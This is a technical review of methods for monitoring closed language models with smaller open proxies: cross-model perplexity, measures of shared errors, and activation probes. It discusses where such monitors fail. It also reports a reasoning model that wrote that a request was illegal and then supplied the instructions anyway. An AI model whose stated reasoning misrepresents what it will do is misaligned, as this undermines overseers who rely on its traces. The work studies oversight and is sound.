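Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B the same multiple-choice questions. They kept GPT-4's answer, but used the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence score. Llama 2 never received GPT-4's answer. The score therefore measures how hard the question is for Llama 2, regardless of which answer GPT-4 chose. If GPT-4 chose A while Llama 2 gave B a probability of 95 percent, the score for A was still 0.95.

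The test covered 12 sets of up to 250 questions each, on subjects from medicine to abstract algebra. The baseline was GPT-4's stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that it gave with each answer. Shrivastava and colleagues mainly measured selective accuracy. They ranked the answers by confidence, computed GPT-4's accuracy on the top 1 percent, the top 2 percent and so on up to 100 percent, and averaged the results. A random ranking would score 73.5 percent, which is GPT-4's ordinary accuracy, and a perfect one would score about 95 percent, given GPT-4's accuracy on each set.

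| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | Selective accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80.5 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1 | 0.66 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence, sampled five times | 82.8 | 0.72 |
| Mixture of sampled confidence and Llama 2's probability | 84.6 | 0.74 |

On its own, Llama 2's probability was barely better than GPT-4's stated confidence. It gave higher selective accuracy on nine of the 12 sets, but on TruthfulQA it lowered AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The benefit was much larger for GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was almost useless. Llama 2's probability raised its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71.

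Mixing the two scores helps because GPT-4's confidence scores are coarse. Across all 12 sets, they took only eight distinct values, compared with 1,456 for Llama 2's probabilities, and half of the questions got a score of 0.9. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1 percent, enough only to break ties, they still got 86 percent of the best mixture's gain in selective accuracy.

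They also looked at why confidence transfers between models. A model tended to be a better surrogate when it and the target answered the same questions correctly. The correlation between correct answers and GPT-4's was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for the 13B version, which was the worse surrogate. They explain that hard questions spread out both models' probabilities, so the surrogate's probabilities can indicate that a question is difficult even if the surrogate can't answer it. But the 70B model is also more accurate, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of ability.

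### A stand-in for GPT-3 on free text

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared a target model's own token probabilities with those of proxy models. This was possible because GPT-3, unlike GPT-4, returned token probabilities at the time. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73 percent of them. The researchers then scored each passage by its average surprise and average entropy per token, using GPT-3 and nine open models.

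The table gives the correlation between these scores and the annotators' ratings of how inaccurate each passage was, for GPT-3 and four of the proxies.

| Source of the probabilities | Average surprise | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA 7B | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| OPT 30B | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J 6B | −0.39 | −0.03 |

Even the best proxy lost much of the signal, and several had negative correlations, which means they assigned lower probabilities to the more accurate passages. Manakul and colleagues attribute this to differences in style, since a model that would have phrased a sentence differently can assign a low probability even to a common word. In terms of the cross-entropy decomposition, the divergence between the models obscured GPT-3's own uncertainty. Accurate passages may also contain more specific names and dates, which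 a weak model cannot predict.

Entropy did better than surprise for all nine proxies, probably because it depends less directly on which word GPT-3 chose, but no proxy came close to repeated sampling. Manakul and colleagues sampled GPT-3 another 20 times and had ChatGPT judge whether each sample supported each sentence. This gave a correlation of 0.78, which was better than even GPT-3's own probabilities.

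Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem of style because the answer is a single letter. This may be one reason the Llama 2 experiment had a better result. Another possible reason is that Llama 2 scored only its own answers and never processed GPT-4's prose.

### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana, in March 2026, returned to having the second model process the target's answer. Let $x$ be the question, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the answer and $q$ the proxy's probabilities. Cross-model perplexity is

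$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

and cross-model entropy is

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \ln q(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $v$ runs over the proxy's whole vocabulary. A perplexity of 1 means that the proxy was certain of every token in advance. A perplexity of 50 means that it was as surprised, on average, as if each token had been one of 50 equally likely choices. One pass over the question and answer gives both numbers.

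Gorbett and Jana used seven models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, Gemma 3 with 270 million, and Mistral and OLMo 3 with 7 billion each. They paired the models as target and proxy, and tested each pair on up to 2,000 questions in each of four settings. The settings were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; TriviaQA with a passage to consult; TriviaQA from memory; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems for which the target wrote out its steps.

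On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the target's own entropy. With the smaller Qwen model as target and the larger as proxy, the researchers sorted the answers into five equal groups by perplexity. The target's accuracy differed by 74 percentage points between the groups with the lowest and highest perplexity. Sorting by the target's own entropy gave a difference of 23 points.

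The method helps most when the target model is confident in its mistakes. On MMLU, OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 for detecting wrong answers, no better than guessing, while the 7B Qwen model's perplexity on the same answers reached 0.90.

The case for using a second model was weaker in the other settings. On TriviaQA with a passage, cross-model entropy averaged 0.74 and the target's own entropy 0.73. Without a passage, the target's own entropy was the best of these signals, at 0.78. An outsider who can't see the target's entropy might still accept a slightly worse proxy, but these results don't show that a second model adds any information beyond the target's own probabilities.

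On GSM8K, perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.58 for the target's entropy. One reason for the small gain is that the formula averages surprise over the whole solution. Suppose a 200-token solution contains one wrong token to which the proxy gave a probability of 0.001, and the proxy gave every other token a probability of 1. The surprise at the wrong token is 6.9, but the average is only 0.035, which gives a perplexity of 1.035. For a one-token answer, the same surprise would give a perplexity of 1,000.

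Scoring only the final number avoids this dilution, but in a test on eight pairs it lowered the mean AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. This is probably because the final number often follows directly from the line before it, so a proxy that has just processed a mistaken calculation assigns the mistaken result a high probability. The same problem limits the usefulness of the proxy's entropy at the end of a long trace.

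### Letting the proxy answer the question

Gorbett and Jana also compared their measures with other ways to use a second model, and with semantic entropy over ten samples from the target. The table gives the mean AUROC for pairs in which the proxy's accuracy was more than five points higher than the target's.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
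| Target's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Ask the proxy whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Proxy answers for itself | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

In the last method, the proxy answers the question without the target's answer, and a program checks whether the two answers match. On GSM8K this did far better than any statistic computed from the target's solution, with an AUROC of 0.985 when the 1B Llama model was the target and the 7B Qwen model was the proxy. The target's mistakes cannot mislead the proxy because the proxy doesn't see them, and two models that both get a word problem wrong will rarely give the same number.

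Having the proxy write its own solution takes more compute, because it has to generate up to 256 tokens one at a time, whereas it can process an existing solution in a single pass. Gorbett and Jana therefore present cross-model perplexity as the more efficient option. On MMLU, though, the answer is a single letter, so writing it takes about as much compute as scoring it, and the two methods perform almost equally well. The case for perplexity is strongest on TriviaQA questions answered from memory, where it came within 0.03 of the proxy's own answers, but those answers were at most eight tokens long and so also took little compute.

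Asking the proxy directly whether the answer was correct gave results close to chance, so a yes-or-no question is evidently a poor way to use small models for this. On GSM8K, a separate test on eight pairs had a mean of 0.46 instead of 0.60. The two tests also gave different results for individual pairs. With the 0.5B Qwen model as target and the 7B model as proxy, one gave 0.63 and the other 0.50.

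### Different families or a stronger proxy

On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no relation between the proxy's advantage in accuracy over the target and the AUROC of its perplexity (a rank correlation of 0.12). Some of the best results came from pairs of similarly sized models from different families, such as OLMo and Qwen. They conclude that models from different families make different confident errors, and that this matters more than having a stronger proxy. On TriviaQA with a passage, however, the correlation was 0.63, and pairs with a large gap in accuracy had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. The proxy seems to need knowledge that the target lacks on this task.

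The individual MMLU scores only partly support the first conclusion. The published scores match the correlation of 0.12 if the two pairs with nearly equal accuracy are left out. Both pairs had an AUROC of only 0.58, and including them raises the correlation to 0.32, though with 15 pairs this could still be chance. One of these two pairs was Mistral and OLMo, which come from different families and were both right 56 percent of the time. Mistral's own entropy reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions, so using a second model from a different family was not enough to improve on it.

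Two of the targets also had a 7B or 8B proxy from their own family and another from a different one:

| Target on MMLU | Larger proxy from the same family | Larger proxy from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama 1B | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In both cases the relative did better. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but they suggest that family diversity is not the main cause. The proxy's ability seems more important. In the three MMLU pairs where the proxy had a billion parameters or fewer, the proxy got 42 or 43 percent of the questions right. These pairs all scored between 0.56 and 0.58, even though the proxy was at least as accurate as the target.

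The clearest failure was on TriviaQA with a passage, where Mistral was right 64 percent of the time and Qwen 65 percent. With Qwen as the proxy, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute the low score to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. Shared gaps would weaken the signal, but they don't explain a score below 0.5, which means that right answers tended to have higher perplexity under Qwen than wrong ones. Wording may have contributed, since a correct answer has high perplexity if its phrasing is unlikely under the proxy. Cross-model entropy, which is less sensitive to phrasing, still reached 0.77 on the same pair.

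### A proxy weaker than its target

Gorbett and Jana tested only proxies that were at least as accurate as the target. They acknowledge this limit and expect the signal to degrade as the gap between the two models shrinks or reverses. Their longest solutions also had only 256 tokens, while a reasoning trace usually has thousands. They therefore did not test a small proxy checking a stronger model after long reasoning, which is what an outsider monitoring a closed model would usually have.

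The 2023 experiments used weaker proxies, but their results are not encouraging. Llama 2 was less accurate than GPT-4, and its probability had an AUROC of only 0.66. On GPT-3's prose, most of the open models were useless or misleading.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a related problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

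If every disagreement with the target counts as an alarm, a weak proxy raises many false alarms. Suppose a target answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the proxy answers the same 100 questions. The proxy agrees with the target on 50 of the 90 correct answers and disagrees on all ten errors. The resulting AUROC of 0.78 looks respectable, but 40 of the 50 alarms are false. If the proxy instead repeats three of the target's ten errors, those three raise no alarm and the AUROC drops to 0.63.

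### Measuring shared mistakes

A monitor of this kind therefore catches fewer errors the more often the two models make the same ones. Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which corrects for this on multiple-choice questions.

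The first step is to compute the observed agreement. For each question, this is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. With $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ as the models' probabilities for option $o$, and averaging over all questions,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average of } \sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The second step estimates how much agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $k$ options, then

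$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

CAPA is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that is possible:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Their expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653$. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.28. Zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike an earlier measure called error consistency.

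Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models had higher CAPA values, meaning their mistakes were more alike. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves. This relationship remained after they controlled for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, the 72B Qwen model rated a 7B Qwen model 71 percent correct and a 70B Llama model 67 percent correct, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

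Kim and colleagues also found that, among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also shared many errors with other companies' models built on different architectures.

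Different models' errors may also be correlated outside exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast score badly. But the study cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

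CAPA's main weakness is its estimate of chance agreement, which assumes that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. In practice, models choose some wrong options much more often than others, and when the answer key is wrong, accurate models all give the same "wrong" answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates chance agreement from how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question, so two models don't count as unusually similar just because they both chose a popular wrong answer.

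### What a different family buys

The natural remedy is to choose a proxy from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it in November, eight months after the cross-model perplexity paper. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

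$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models have error rates of 20 percent and the correlation is 0.36, they accept the same 9.8 percent of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering one model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 8.1 percent. So making the proxy moderately more accurate can reduce shared errors as much as making it considerably more independent.

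The measured benefit of changing families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements with simple classifiers trained on their activations. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9 against 9.8 percent). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9 against 8.4 percent). These results concern fixed claims, and errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing. The results weaken an earlier suggestion by two of the same researchers that a diverse peer is an adequate checker.

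Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without an answer key by giving both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11 percent were. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so checking for contradictions can't find them.

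Family names may also be a crude guide to how different two models are. Tieman and Markou measured this difference from text alone. They compressed two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts to see how much structure the answers shared beyond their length and mix of characters. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was weak (the average partial correlation was −0.22), but five-model panels chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than panels of similar ability. The measure needs only a model's answers, so an outsider could apply it to a closed model.

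### Why similarity helps and hurts

Shrivastava and colleagues found that a second model worked better when it got the same questions right as the target. Gorbett and Jana found that a second model was useful when it did not share the target's error. When OLMo, the target, got an MMLU question wrong and Llama, the second model, got it right, perplexity averaged 154 times its usual level for correct answers. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of mistake.

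On a hard question, two similar models may both divide their probability among several options. If the target then guesses wrongly, the surrogate's low confidence is a useful warning, even though the surrogate might have guessed the same way. On a common misconception, both models may assign 99 percent probability to the same wrong answer, and neither method will detect the error. If only the surrogate is confident of the correct answer, cross-model perplexity will be high, but Shrivastava and colleagues' score will assign high confidence to the target's wrong answer. Similarity between the models therefore helps to find errors the target is uncertain about, but makes its confident errors harder to detect.

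Fine-tuning a proxy on the target's traces should involve the same trade-off, but none of these experiments included it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

An outsider who wants to detect both when the target model's reasoning has settled and when its answer is wrong could use two proxies. One would resemble the target and follow its trace to decide when to stop. The other would come from a different developer, answer the question without seeing the trace, and be as accurate a model as the outsider can run. But if the closed model is better than every open one, the second proxy will be weaker than the target and will disagree with it on many questions that the target got right.

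## Tests of reading text through a small model's hidden states

The proxies in the previous section supplied only probabilities, which a model produces at the end of its computation. Anyone who runs an open model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, and train a classifier on them. This method can still check a closed model because it needs only that model's text.

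### From activations to a score

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. The layers contain attention heads. For each token, a head gives that token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

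Building a detector takes four steps:

1. Run the proxy once over the question, the target's answer and any source document, without generating any text.
2. Record hidden states, attention weights or both.
3. Reduce them to a list of features of fixed length, for example by averaging over the tokens of the answer.
4. Train a classifier to predict a label from these features, using answers that people or software have already labelled.

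The labels determine what a detector finds. The detectors in this section learned to find unsupported statements, wrong answers or unsafe responses, and none was built to tell whether reasoning has settled. EAT needs no labels, but it can measure only how certain the proxy is.

### Eighteen features from one pass

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes such a detector for hallucinations, here meaning statements that a source document does not support. The proxy processes the document, the question and the answer, and the detector computes eighteen features in five groups.

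| Group | What the features measure |
|---|---|
| Activity in each layer | The size of the hidden state; how much attention each head gives the document and how widely it spreads; the size of the feed-forward output, which the researchers link to recall from memory |
| Predictions | What the proxy would predict if it stopped a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its layers; the perplexity of the answer |
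| Text comparisons | The answer's length relative to the document; the words they share; the score of a separate hallucination detector, Vectara's HHEM-2.1 |
| Trends across layers | Averages over seven selected layers; whether the hidden state keeps growing |
| Attention token by token | The lowest value, the variation and the slope of attention to the document over the course of the answer |

Many features have a separate value for each layer or head, so the classifier receives between 491 and 2,135 numbers, depending on the proxy. In one of its component classifiers, attention to the document and the spread of attention accounted for more than 88 percent of the measured feature importance.

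The last group starts from a grounding score for each answer token $i$,

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{N_L N_H}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{t\in \text{document}} \alpha_{i,t}^{l,h}$$

where $\alpha_{i,t}^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to document token $t$, and $N_L$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of layers and of heads per layer. Suppose a hotel's listing mentions free parking but no pool, and the target writes that the hotel has free parking and a pool. If $\tau$ is 0.6 at "parking" and 0.2 at "pool", the lowest value points to the invented detail.

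Singh and colleagues trained on 70 percent of 72,135 labelled samples from five datasets and combined four types of classifier. They also trained a specialised version on one of the datasets, RAGTruth, which contains six models' responses to tasks with a source document. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages. The specialised version did better than the general one on RAGTruth with every proxy. The table gives the specialised version's AUROC on RAGTruth, followed by the general version's results on LLM-AggreFact, which the researchers kept out of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and hallucinated answers.

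| Proxy | AUROC on RAGTruth | Balanced accuracy on new data (%) | Features that reversed on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.825 | 67.8 | 8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.819 | 68.7 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.814 | 67.8 | 8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.824 | 67.1 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 69.0 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.819 | 68.6 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.837 | 69.9 | 6 |

The largest proxy has 18 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the RAGTruth scores differ by only 0.023. Singh and colleagues emphasize that the 3B Llama model beat the 8B one, but the difference of 0.005 is too small to mean much. The main practical result is that a half-billion-parameter model, which runs on almost any computer, does nearly as well as the others when it is given the relevant facts.

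### How far the RAGTruth result carries

The researchers report that their method beats ReDeEP by 7.4 to 10.3 percentage points, which would be remarkable for an outside reader because ReDeEP uses the generating model's own activations. However, most of the advantage disappears if ReDeEP's AUROC is 0.824 rather than the 0.733 they use. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) list the higher figure in *Grounding Probes* and note that ReDeEP's figures come from single Llama models rather than all six generators.

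The test may also have been easier than it looks. RAGTruth has one response to each prompt from each of six models. Singh and colleagues split its 15,090 training responses into 70 percent for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing, and do not mention keeping responses to the same document together. If they split the responses at random, about 99.8 percent of the test responses ($1 - 0.3^5$) would have had at least one response to the same document in the training set.

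The study does not show how well the detector works on GPT-4's text, which would be the most relevant result for an outsider monitoring a closed model. It reports a figure of 0.849 for GPT-4 with each of its two best proxies, but the group it labels GPT-4 is not a set of GPT-4's responses. RAGTruth includes text from GPT-4, but the processed dataset had lost the names of the generators, so the researchers formed six "synthetic groupings" of 377 responses, as they disclose among their limitations.

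On LLM-AggreFact, the detector scored 5.1 to 7.9 points below the 75.0 percent reached by MiniCheck-FT5, a model built to check claims against documents. Between six and nine features also reversed direction, so values typical of hallucinations in the training data were typical of faithful answers in the new data. Singh and colleagues blame document length. They had cut documents to 1,200 characters for training, while the new ones average about 3,000. The share of words an answer has in common with its document falls as the document gets longer, whether or not the answer is faithful. They expect retraining on longer documents and additional data to narrow the gap to between one and three points, but have not yet shown this.

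HHEM's score was one of the few features that stayed stable on the new data. The study reports no result that leaves out this score, so it is unclear how well the proxy's activations would have performed without it.

### A single layer and a linear classifier

Rathmayr and colleagues used a much simpler detector. It averages the proxy's hidden states at one middle layer over the response's tokens, compresses the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability. It uses no attention features or outside detector. On RAGTruth's official test set of 2,700 responses, AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3B proxy to 0.894 with a 14B one. The eighteen features therefore do not seem necessary, although the two studies used different test responses, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

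The compression matters because a classifier with thousands of inputs can overfit 15,090 examples. AUROC was about 0.01 higher on the training data than on the test data with compression, compared with 0.087 to 0.202 higher without it or a similar constraint.

The researchers also asked the same four proxies directly whether any part of the response lacked support. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. They conclude that the hidden state contains information that the proxy's answer leaves out. The comparison favours the hidden states because the classifier that reads them was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompted models had no such training. LettuceDetect, a text classifier with 396 million parameters trained on the same annotations, reached 0.864, so training probably explains much of the gap. Averaging LettuceDetect's score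 with the 14B proxy's raised AUROC to 0.924, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain information a trained text classifier misses.

In this study, one classifier also worked for all six generators, and leaving a generator out of the training data lowered the classifier's score by only about 0.02. A fixed alarm threshold transferred less well. RAGTruth's annotators found unsupported content in 34.9 percent of the test responses overall, but in only about 10 percent for two of the generators. For those two, F1 fell to about 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of bad responses caught. A detector would have an F1 of 0.40 if it caught 60 percent of the bad responses and 70 percent of its alarms were false. An outsider monitoring a model that rarely hallucinates would have to set the threshold using that model's own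 responses.

Neither study shows how to check an answer when there is no document. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested this on TriviaQA, whose questions the models answered from memory. Each detector was trained on its own model's answers and then scored other models' answers. This worked even between Qwen3 and Gemma 3, though each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. On any given model's answers, the largest detector, with 32 billion parameters, usually did best. Size probably matters more here because the detector must have the facts in its weights, as with cross-model perplexity, while checking an answer against a document mostly requires comparing the two.

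Like Singh and colleagues' system, these detectors did poorly on new kinds of question. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third, their method scored between 0.52 and 0.63, and an ordinary linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

### Removing steps from a reasoning trace

The experiments so far used finished answers. Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used reasoning traces in *Reasoning Denoiser* (July 2026), which includes a test with a proxy. They start from the premise that most of a trace is of little use for judging the answer. They classified 4,355 steps that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME 2024 problems, and found that 24 percent were irrelevant and 49 percent repeated points that later steps state better.

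To find the useful steps without human labels, their method, REDE, measures how much attention the last token of the answer gives to each step. If $a_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$, averaged over the heads of the final layer, the score of step $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{t \in \text{step } i} a_t$$

A three-token step with weights of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.001 would score 0.006. On the labelled traces, informative steps averaged 0.0065, repetitions 0.0033 and irrelevant steps 0.0021.

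The scores for individual traces are noisy, so REDE uses them only as training data. A small network learns to place the hidden states of high-scoring steps close together and those of low-scoring steps far apart. On a new trace, REDE removes the steps that the network places furthest from their neighbours, typically 70 percent of all steps. The remaining steps can go to any detector.

A check on Qwen3-8B supports using attention as the signal. Removing the 70 percent of steps with the most attention lowered a probe's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.80 to 0.57, while removing the 70 percent with the least raised it to 0.85. In another check, the model answered 140 mathematics problems again from traces that REDE had filtered. It got 80.0 percent right, compared with 81.4 percent from the full traces, a difference of two problems.

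All of this requires the target's activations. For the black-box test, Fang and colleagues gave the questions and traces of two 8B targets to Qwen3-32B, which selected the steps using its own activations. They then returned the shortened trace to the target and asked it to rate its certainty in the answer on a six-point scale from "Very Certain" to "Very Uncertain". The table gives the AUROC of that stated certainty. The last column shows the results when REDE used the target's own activations.

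| Target | Questions | Full trace | Filtered by proxy | Filtered by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.566 | 0.599 | 0.619 |
| | Mathematics | 0.697 | 0.743 | 0.761 |
| | Code | 0.791 | 0.821 | 0.845 |
| | Multi-hop facts | 0.509 | 0.568 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.504 | 0.584 | 0.611 |
| | Mathematics | 0.572 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| | Code | 0.789 | 0.821 | 0.839 |
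| | Multi-hop facts | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.695 |

The proxy helped in all eight cases and achieved 55 to 75 percent of the gain from the target's own activations. The largest improvements were 5.9 points for the DeepSeek model, on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, and 8.0 points for Qwen3-8B, on TruthfulQA. Both scores started near chance and stayed below 0.60. The test sets were also small, with about 200 questions for TruthfulQA and 250 for the multi-hop set.

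The DeepSeek target and its proxy share neither a base family nor a known teacher, unlike the pairs in the EAT experiments. But the proxy had four times as many parameters as either target. Someone monitoring a leading closed model would have to use a proxy smaller than the target, and the experiment does not show whether a small model's attention would select the right steps in a stronger model's reasoning. Qwen3-32B also both chose the steps and supplied the labels for which answers were correct.

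The proxy in this method is only a filter. The judgement about the answer comes from the target, which an outsider has to pay to call again.

### Probes on the target's own activations

Some of the best results on predicting misconduct use activations that an outsider cannot obtain. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the response would be safe. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model respond from there, and labeled the response with each benchmark's evaluator. Their probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the latest sentence.

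The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for predicting which responses from the 7B model s1.1 are safe. The harmfulness classifiers are the benchmarks' own evaluators, applied to the trace instead of the response.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the target's activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, given the trace | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
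| ModernBERT, trained on the traces | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |

On a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also did better than the full GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The reasoning text was often misleading. In one trace, s1.1 wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the instructions anyway. The probe could also predict the final response early, with an F1 that rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end.

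The probe's lead was less clear on the two distilled DeepSeek models. It still had the highest F1, but a harmfulness classifier did better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, scoring 53.2 to the probe's 52.7 on one model and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other. All five models had learned to reason from mathematics and science problems, with no further safety training, so their reasoning traces may predict their behavior unusually poorly.

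Every probe in Chan and colleagues' study used the activations of the model that wrote the trace. They repeated the experiment on models of different sizes and families, but used a new probe for each and ran no tests across models. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about proxies.

### What a proxy's activations cannot inherit

The probe's advantage could come from information in the trace that the other monitors fail to use, or from information in the target's state that the trace does not contain. A proxy can match the first kind of advantage but not the second, because the data-processing argument applies to its activations as well as its probabilities.

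Suppose two models write the same trace in reply to the same harmful request, and one then refuses while the other complies. Probes on each model's own activations might tell the two cases apart. A proxy that reads the two texts has the same activations both times, so any classifier built on them must give both cases the same score. Training on one target's labelled responses would help a little, because the classifier could learn general tendencies, such as that this target often complies after mentioning the law. It still couldn't detect the target's state in a particular run.

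The study doesn't separate the two causes. ModernBERT learned from the same labels as the probe and did worse, which suggests that the target's state matters. But ModernBERT is small, and its results varied widely between runs. GPT-4.1 is far more capable, but it had at most 100 labelled examples in its prompt, and OpenAI's moderation policy prevented the researchers from fine-tuning it for this purpose. The natural comparison would be a probe on another model's activations, trained on the same traces.

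In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its factual and mathematical errors better than another model's do. They took hidden states from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as each processed a question, and trained probes on them to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. But the models agreed about 75 to 80 percent of the time on which questions they got right, so a probe could predict one model's success largely from signs that the other would succeed.

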